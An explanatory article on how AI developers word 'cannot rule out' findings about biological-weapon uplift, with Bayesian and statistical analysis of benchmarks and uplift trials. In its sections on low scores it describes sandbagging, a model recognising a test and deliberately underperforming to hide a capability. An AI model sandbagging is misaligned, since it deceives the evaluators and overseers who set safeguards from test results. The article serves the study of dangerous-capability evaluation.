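# "Cannot rule out" findings in AI biology risk assessments and what they assert

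## What is a "cannot rule out" finding?

A "cannot rule out" finding is a statement by an AI developer or outside evaluator that the evidence does not exclude the possibility that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In biology, this means the ability to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued such a finding in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had never applied before. It announced that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic's longer account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), reports that Claude Opus 4 had so clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

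Under ASL-2, the baseline for all earlier Claude models, Anthropic trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added tighter security against non-state attackers. It also added classifiers, separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of content, at first only content about biological weapons. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks for a model that it had not found to be dangerous, and it kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. It had partly made this decision after Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it resolved to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need by then.

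### Uplift, thresholds and testers

Developers assess uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A model can reproduce a lot of virology and still be of little use to an attacker if a search engine would have found the same information. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that measured uplift by giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a rubric.

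Most testing is less elaborate. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically), red-team exercises (experts probing a model interactively, often by simulating an attack) and controlled studies like the one above. Only controlled studies measure a model's effect on people, so anyone using the other two methods has to infer the uplift from the model's performance.

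A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words in a developer's safety policy, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold for ASL-3 was CBRN-3, the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The equivalent in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections.

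None of these definitions contains a number. Someone has to judge what score on a virology test amounts to "significantly" or "meaningfully", so the conclusion can remain uncertain even when the scores are exact. The definitions also concern the model without its protections. Testers often work with a "helpful-only" version, from which the developer has removed the safeguards, and a finding about that version does not imply that the public product will give the same help. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), are a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards.

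A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safety decisions. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, call it a "model card". The developer does much of the testing itself and hires outsiders for work it can't do itself. Anthropic worked with the consultancy Deloitte and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI wrote test questions with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. Under voluntary agreements, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tested Anthropic's models before release.

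Developers differ in how much testing they report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists more than ten reported evaluations in biology and chemistry for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. A developer that reports no tests will issue no "cannot rule out" finding, so the absence of such a finding doesn't show that a model is safe.

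### What the developers wrote

What could not be ruled out changed even within Anthropic. In May 2025, the company could not rule out a need for safeguards. In September, it wrote that it could no longer "confidently rule out" the model's ability to uplift people with basic technical backgrounds. That ability depends on the model and its users, but the need for safeguards also depends on the company's policy, and a cautious policy can create the need while the ability is absent. A company that cannot confidently rule something out may also still think it unlikely.

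Anthropic was willing to rule things out when it thought its evidence allowed it, so the phrase was not boilerplate. In the May report, it judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds, and that Claude Opus 4 did not require the stricter ASL-4.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but that it would treat the launch as High capability as a precaution. OpenAI lacked proof that the capability was present, whereas Anthropic had lacked proof that a capability was absent. These statements are easy to confuse because both are true when the evidence is inconclusive. But a lack of definitive evidence that a model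 could help a novice cause such harm is not in itself a reason for precaution, since the same evidence is lacking for a spelling checker.

OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, the new one was somewhat better, and steps that look minor one at a time can together carry a model over the threshold. A company can also lack "definitive" evidence and still have a good deal of evidence short of proof. Seven outside experts who tried the unprotected agent saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought that inexperienced users, the group OpenAI's threshold is about, would still need practical skills and judgement. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used almost the same wording for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5.

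Google DeepMind adopted the phrase late, then gave it a formal role. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated 1 August 2025, reported that the model had enough technical knowledge, in certain scenarios and stages, to reach an "early alert threshold", a test result that warns of a nearby critical capability level (CCL). The company said it needed further study to determine whether the model had reached the CCL itself, and it added protections in the meantime. In November, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* described the same case again, saying that the company at first "could not rule out" that Deep Think had reached the level and that later analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met". Anthropic had raised such a reversal only as a possibility for Claude Opus 4.

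The same report sets out a standing category for models that may have reached a CCL. Google DeepMind designates a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" if the evidence and the threat models (the company's accounts of how an attack might unfold) do not exclude that possibility, and it adds protections accordingly. The determination includes a safety margin for the limits of the tests and threat models, so a model could receive the label even if the best single estimate puts it below the CCL.

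A change in the threshold's definition between August and November complicates the Deep Think reversal, although the threshold was still called CBRN Uplift Level 1. In August it concerned significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that would substantially increase the ability to cause a mass casualty event. In November it concerned uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that would produce additional expected harm at severe scale. When Google DeepMind reported the reversal, it did not specify which definition the later analysis had used.

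By 2026 Anthropic was using different wording and had replaced CBRN-3 with two thresholds: CB-1, for significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using known chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential, and CB-2, for novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and wrote that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities". This statement describes how Anthropic handles the model, so it can be true whether or not the model has those capabilities. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 5 is broadly more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it had already "conservatively" treated this way. By this reasoning, each stronger successor can be treated the same way without anyone settling whether the earlier model passed CB-1. Anthropic has since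 used the same wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Anthropic was much firmer about CB-2, saying it had "determined" that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold. This asserts that the capability is absent, which a "cannot rule out" finding does not do. The determination also relies on a comparison, here with Claude Mythos 5, which Opus 5 matched or slightly surpassed on automated tests. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, partly because of a day-long exercise in designing proteins for a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another. Three runs are few to weigh against a whole battery of tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run the experiment at scale. A later outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, examines the company's equally negative CB-2 verdict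 on that model.

The older phrase is still in use. Google published the safety documents for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and the blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model card's summary of frontier safety "cannot rule out various thresholds". Google DeepMind's accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on CBRN, including a section on a newer source of doubt, whether a model notices that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses a different format, with CBRN in an assessment of dual-use capabilities, separate from its measurements of malicious use and loss of control.

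| Date | Developer | Model | Verdict on the threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | no "definitive evidence" of High capability | those for High capability |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | "More evaluation needed" | additional protections |
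| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking | no "definitive evidence" of High capability | those for High capability |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | "CCL not reached" | protections continued as a precaution |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | treated as having CB-1; "does not cross" CB-2 | ASL-3 |

The verdicts vary much more than the safeguards. For example, Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold but still released it with precautionary protections against CBRN misuse.

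### Three readings

The research organisation Epoch AI concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing tests give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It also concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. Both conclusions can be right if the finding behind ASL-3 is a weaker claim than "this model can help an amateur make a weapon", or a different kind of claim.

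A "cannot rule out" finding might mean that, given the evidence, the chance that the model has reached the threshold is too large to dismiss. It might instead reflect a choice about the burden of proof, with the developer treating the model as over the threshold until someone shows that it is not. Or it might mean that the chance, whatever its exact size, is above an action threshold, the point above which taking the precaution is better than not taking it, given the downsides of each.

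## What evidence would rule the capability out?

Evidence rules out a capability if a model with that capability would probably have produced different evidence. Most biology tests supply such evidence only when a model does badly. A model that cannot work out on paper why a virology experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through a real one, so a low score counts strongly against the capability. A high score shows that the model has some of the knowledge a guide would need, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

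An assessor concludes that a model lacks a capability if it scores below a test's rule-out threshold, and that it has the capability if it scores above a rule-in threshold. If a test has only a rule-out threshold, a model that scores above it can't be ruled out by that test, but the assessor has little more reason to believe that it has the capability.

### The asymmetry in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how lopsided such a test can be. Suppose that an assessor initially gives a model a 5% chance of having the capability. A model with the capability would pass the test (score above the rule-out threshold) 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 50% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. After a pass, the probability is:

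P(capable | pass) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.0475 / 0.5225 ≈ 9%

The top of the fraction covers the cases in which the model is capable and passes, and the bottom covers all passes. Among 1,000 such models, about 48 capable ones and 475 incapable ones would pass, so a pass mostly picks out incapable models. After a failure, the probability is:

P(capable | fail) = (0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.0025 / 0.4775 ≈ 0.5%

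A failure cuts the probability to about a tenth of what it was, while a pass less than doubles it. The table shows how both results change with the two pass rates, using an initial probability of 5% in every row.

| Kind of test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
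| Weak elicitation | 60% | 50% | 6% | 4% |
| Near saturation, or leaked answers | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Very demanding test | 50% | 1% | 72% | 2.6% |

The test in the last row could support a rule-in threshold. Hardly any incapable models pass it, so a pass is strong evidence of the capability. But half of the capable models also fail it, so failing it is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability than failing the easier test in the first row.

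Five passes on independent tests like the one in the example would raise the probability from 5% to about 57%. Biology tests are not independent, so five passes on them would raise it less. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes in a post on the lessons of a laboratory trial that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. If one general ability explains all five passes, the later passes add little evidence to the first.

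### Why a low score may mislead

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if a model with that capability would have passed. That depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and the removal of refusals. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. With a rule-out threshold of 20%, testers would have cleared the model on the earlier result.

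Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish a minimum for what a model can do but never a maximum, because testers have no principled way of knowing that they have found the best method. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that scores are typically lower bounds, but argues that a bad score from a properly elicited model should increase confidence that the model does not pose the corresponding risk.

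This disagreement is partly about whom the testers have to outdo. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think testers can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a state could. Several of the developers' thresholds concern help for novices, so a low score after testers have seriously tried to elicit the capability is strong evidence that the model hasn't reached those thresholds. It is weaker evidence about thresholds such as CB-2, which covers novel weapons, because the user of concern may be an expert with time and money. Even the conclusion about novices can become outdated, because outsiders may spend months building tools that make a released model more useful, as METR points out.

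Refusals also make test results harder to interpret. Marking them as wrong answers can make a knowledgeable model look ignorant, while leaving them out produces a set of questions that may be easier or harder than the full test. When SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it compared the model with others on a test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. On a separate set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so many prompts that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest, although OpenAI had switched off the external filter on biological content. In some of those cases, the model declined a task and then completed part of it anyway.

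A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio regards this as an increasingly relevant source of uncertainty that nobody has conclusively resolved. Sandbagging especially weakens rule-out evidence because it produces low scores from models that have the capability, which are the ones the test should catch. Developers also have an incentive to keep scores low as scores come to determine which safeguards they must apply. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying capability continued to grow.

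### Why a high score may mislead

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, one of the most widely used tests in this area, has 322 questions about practical virology. Many are about what went wrong in an experiment, and some include images. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the three dozen experts who took portions of the test averaged only 22%. Getting credit for a question requires selecting all the correct answers, which helps to explain the low average.

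Models passed this level quickly. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A year later, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0%, above every expert who had taken the test. The only other model SecureBio had seen do this was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, but these may cover a different selection of questions, so they do not necessarily show further progress.

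The test has lost much of its value for ruling the capability out, even though a score of 52% leaves a lot of room for improvement. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. This can happen well short of full marks, once models pass the level that assessors had treated as reassuring. METR explains that companies used to rely on models doing worse than experts, and that most biology benchmarks can no longer provide this reassurance. In a December 2025 talk about SecureBio's work, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) already described many of the tests as "pretty much saturated".

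SecureBio argues that saturated tests can still track improvement from one model to the next, provided that old and new tests overlap for a few generations. But danger may not rise steadily even if scores do. SecureBio notes that coding agents became widely useful very suddenly once they were good enough for many real tasks, and nobody can say in advance where a similar threshold lies in biology.

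Leaked answers have a similar effect on the calculation. If a test's questions and answers end up in training data, a model may pass by memorising them, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Test developers guard against this by keeping some questions private. However, privacy makes a test harder for outsiders to check, and the most realistic tests are also the most hazardous to publish.

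Even a new, unleaked test measures only what its questions cover. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the Virology Capabilities Test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". It also reports results only for the text-only questions, omitting 172 that require images, although much laboratory work depends on visual observation. Cai adds that the test covers only single exchanges, in which the model receives a description of a problem and answers it. A beginner working in a laboratory may not know which details to include in that description.

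People who use AI models can score much lower on the test than the models do alone. In a study by Scale AI's research division, cited by Hindustan Times, biology novices who took the test with help from AI models scored 28%, which is above the experts' average but about half of what the latest models score alone. Studies of this kind can be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from non-scientific backgrounds for its written tests and 47 people with scientific and programming experience for its computer-based tasks.

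Developers are trying to make the tests more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI argued that existing benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results because they rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers. Using raw data should make a high score somewhat more meaningful, but interpreting data is still a different skill from running the experiments that produce it.

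### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio sorts the possible evidence about AI and biological risk into four tiers. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, which draw on past weapons programmes, interviews with experts and comparisons with other fields. The second is tests of models, from multiple-choice questions to long tasks in simulated research environments. The third is uplift studies in real laboratories, and the highest is actual attacks or near misses involving AI.

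Evidence from the top tier would come too late, and SecureBio doubts that even an attack would necessarily settle the question. The first attacker to succeed with AI would probably have been almost capable of the attack without it, so investigators would struggle to establish that the model made the difference. Uplift studies are therefore the strongest evidence anyone could want to collect.

Critics of biology tests say the tests don't measure the obstacles that attackers would face, and ask why developers don't go straight to such studies. Epoch AI's criticism of developers' evaluations is partly of this kind. SecureBio concedes that the link between test scores and potential for harm is poorly understood. It mainly replies that testers can run a benchmark on every new model, while a proper uplift study needs many participants and a lot of time. In its view, people who dismiss tests wholesale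 are demanding a quality of evidence that the field cannot produce as fast as companies release models.

METR's figures seem to weaken the financial part of this reply. It puts the cost of the largest laboratory trial so far at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The trial's cost was within the usual range for a serious test. Testers can reuse a benchmark cheaply, but METR observes that this advantage shrinks if most benchmarks become too easy for models within months. It considers the availability of skilled staff the main constraint on running more trials.

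The argument about speed is stronger, but it is a better reason to run tests than to draw strong conclusions from a pass. SecureBio proposes combining the two types of evidence. Researchers could examine where models helped or misled people during a trial, then look for test questions on which the same models succeed or fail in the same way. Scores on those questions would serve as "correlates of uplift", cheap measurements that predict the result of an expensive trial, much as vaccine researchers use antibody levels to predict protection. Researchers would need several trials with different results to check that the scores predict them.

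### A trial in a real laboratory

Before 2026, the main public uplift studies concerned planning and information. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four of them in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. One had no comparison group. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 found no statistically significant uplift over the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without enough detail for Peppin and colleagues to judge its significance. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but acknowledged that the studies were limited and that later models could differ.

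*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial of AI assistance with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

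The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group. All participants first received four hours of training in using such models, then worked alone in up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They received objectives but no instructions for achieving them, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

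The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used only harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The preregistered main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any individual task either.

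Other measures favoured AI more. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes as a positive trend. But step completion rates matter less than the main measure if people who get further still don't finish.

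Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results from all five. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, a moderate reduction, and 2.62, well over a doubling (the 95% credible interval). They did this analysis after seeing that the planned one had little statistical power, so it deserves less weight than one specified in advance.

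The participants' behaviour suggests that they sometimes found it hard to get good answers from the models or to use them. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though many laboratory problems are visible. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

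### How much uplift the trial excludes

A trial that finds no significant difference can mean that no difference exists or that the trial was too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference 90% of the time. The actual rates were far lower, and the nine completions in total were too few for a precise comparison. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

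From the raw results, Hong and colleagues calculated that the completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also calculated that a trial with this baseline had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates is nearly the same as a doubling of the success rate.

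Bayes' rule allows this result to be compared with a test score. If an assessor gives a 5% probability to AI doubling the odds and otherwise expects no effect, a null result lowers that probability only to about 3.4%, because it would occur about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and 95% of the time if it had no effect. The AI group's slightly worse result would lower the probability somewhat further. This is still much weaker evidence than the failure in the first row of the table, although it comes from a higher tier of SecureBio's hierarchy.

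Some rough arithmetic, which is not from Hong and colleagues, shows how large a trial would need to be to exclude a doubling. Suppose that AI has no effect and that 6.6% of people in both groups complete the tasks, with n people per group. The variance of the natural logarithm of the measured ratio is then approximately:

2 × (1 − 0.066) / (0.066 × n) ≈ 28.3 / n

The aim is to reject a doubling in 80% of such trials, using a one-sided test with a 5% error rate. For this, the logarithm of 2, which is 0.693, has to equal at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

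n ≈ 2.487² × 28.3 / 0.693² ≈ 364

Excluding a doubling would therefore take about 360 people per group, nearly five times as many as took part in the trial. Detecting a real doubling would take around 250 per group, because there would be more successes to count. Excluding a 50% increase would take more than 1,000. Low completion rates cause most of the difficulty. If 18.8% of the internet group had finished, as the researchers expected, about 110 people per group would have been enough to exclude a doubling. Future trials could therefore need far fewer people if they gave participants more time or chose tasks that more of them can finish.

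The result is still evidence against very large effects. The AI group's completion rate of 5.2% is hard to reconcile with the 40.4% that the researchers had planned for. It also surprised forecasters, who on average had predicted 27% for that group and 12% for the other. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk converged on a narrower range after participants learned the result and saw one another's forecasts. The same forecasters thought that even if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

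Excluding a doubling may not be enough to rule out a capability threshold. The developers' definitions contain no number, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Without a number, nobody can say how many participants a conclusive trial needs. A trial of novices also cannot show whether a model has reached a threshold that concerns experts. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

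### Why trials fall behind the models

The trial's result applies to models from mid-2025. METR counts four frontier models launched during the trial, and participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last few weeks. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, but a team of four took more than a year to prepare and run this trial. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

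A later analysis of the participants' records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that this delay matters. In the DNA-assembly task, participants had to choose the right components before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong components, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their final attempt.

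Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. Still, the models' advice evidently caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models used in the trial made several serious errors that their 2026 successors avoid, and that the older models performed much worse on badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Only such a trial can measure how much greater, because a novice who gets correct advice on one step may still get stuck on the next.

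A null result therefore becomes weaker evidence with each new model. A positive result would stay relevant for longer, as a reader commented on SecureBio's post, because if one model gives people substantial uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. Trials are therefore better suited to showing that a threshold has been crossed than to ruling out the capability in each new model, whereas most benchmarks are better suited to ruling it out.

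METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks for the models released in between. It acknowledges that this works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back if a later trial finds uplift. SecureBio says Active Site is planning follow-up trials to study other kinds of user and address weaknesses in the method. None appears to have reported results by early November 2026, so the models now in use have still not been tested in a randomised laboratory trial.

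## How did Anthropic conclude that it could not rule out the threshold for Claude Opus 4?

In May 2025, Anthropic reported mixed results from ten biology evaluations of Claude Opus 4, seven for the ASL-3 threshold and three for the stricter ASL-4 threshold. On one test, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set for ruling in the ASL-3 capability, but on another it did no better than two older models that Anthropic had already cleared.

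Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which runs such tests, summarised the results in a report that also covered versions of the model saved during training. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, then made the decision. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that, under that policy, a model needed the stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold.

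### The planning trial

Only one of the ten evaluations measured what people could do with the model. In that trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without help from Claude. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic hired eight to ten people for each group through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. Participants could use any software but received no advice on how to use it. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each Claude group's average by the internet-only group's, which gave 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4.

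Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, a mistake that would have made the plan fail in practice. In September 2025, Anthropic added that participants who used Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these mistakes than the internet group. If the trial had counted only plans without critical failures, every group would have scored zero and Anthropic could not have calculated any uplift.

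However, a score of zero is not very reassuring in a group of only nine. If 28% of people with access to Opus 4 could write a plan without critical failures, a group of nine would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The trial result is therefore consistent with a success rate of up to roughly a quarter.

Anthropic judged that an uplift of at most 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of at least 5× would create significant additional risk. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from earlier in 2025, Anthropic had worked out these limits for a "real-world" trial, in which participants would also need materials, equipment, practical skill and persistence. It adopted similar limits for the written trial to be conservative, although it considered written plans a much weaker proxy for real-world performance.

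Opus 4's 2.53× is below 2.8×, so it is within the range Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This is consistent with the limit, because the true value could be above 2.8× even though the estimate is below it, especially since the estimate comes from fewer than 20 people.

### Why 2.53× did not rule out 2.8×

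Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that an effect is at least as large as some limit that matters. The researcher concludes that the effect is smaller only if the data contradict that assumption. An ordinary significance test starts instead from the assumption that there is no effect. Drug regulators use equivalence testing to check that a generic medicine delivers nearly the same dose as the original.

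The researcher calculates a confidence interval for the effect and checks whether the whole interval lies within the limits. Only the upper limit matters for uplift, so to rule out an uplift of 2.8×, the upper end of the interval has to fall below 2.8. Statisticians would call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test, but the reasoning is the same.

Anthropic gave no interval for the uplift, but it did give a margin for each group's average: 25% ± 13% for the internet group, 63% ± 13% for Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic doesn't define "±" in its description of the trial. It could mean the standard deviation (how widely individual scores varied), the standard error (the uncertainty in the average) or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. An approximate interval for the uplift can be calculated under each meaning. The calculations below are not Anthropic's and use the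 rounded averages, which give a ratio of 2.52 for Opus 4 and 1.68 for Sonnet 4.

Suppose that "±" is the standard deviation and that each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then 13 / √9 ≈ 4.33 percentage points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio is approximately:

√[(4.33 / 25)² + (4.33 / 63)²] ≈ 0.186

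The 95% interval runs from 2.52 / e^(1.96 × 0.186) to 2.52 × e^(1.96 × 0.186), or about 1.75 to 3.6. The same method gives the other intervals in the table.

| Meaning of "±" | Uplift from Claude Opus 4, 95% interval | Uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.75–3.6 | 1.15–2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4–4.4 | 0.9–3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8–7.5 | 0.5–5.3 |

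The standard error is the least likely meaning. With nine people per group, it would imply a standard deviation of 39 points around an average of 25%. If scores ran from 0% to 100%, nearly everyone in the internet group would have had to score close to either end, which would be odd for a detailed rubric that gives credit for separate steps. The intervals in that row are also the least reliable, because the approximation works badly when the divisor is such an uncertain average.

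All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, so whatever Anthropic meant by "±", the trial could not exclude an uplift above the acceptable limit. Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53× as a pass. The data are just as compatible with an uplift well below 2.53×, so they do not show that Opus 4 exceeded the limit.

A trial this small could have cleared only a model with a much smaller measured effect than Opus 4's. If "±" is the standard deviation, then with nine people per group, the estimate would have had to be about 1.9× or less for the upper end of the interval to fall below the published limit of 2.8×. Clearing a model with Opus 4's estimate of 2.52× would have taken about 110 people per group. So if Anthropic wanted statistical confidence, the trial could not have been as lenient as the published limit suggests.

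For Sonnet 4, two of the three intervals also include 2.8, but one of them does so only because a 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Equivalence tests usually allow 5% on the side that matters. By that standard, if "±" means the half-width of a 95% interval, Sonnet 4's upper bound falls from 3.0 to about 2.7, just under the 2.8 limit. Opus 4's upper bound stays above 2.8 under every meaning of "±".

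The difference between the two models was clearer in the trial. Their averages were 21 points apart, which is statistically significant unless "±" is a standard error. Part of the gap may exist because participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned further analysis but did not expect the results to change its decision.

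### Could the trial have ruled the capability in?

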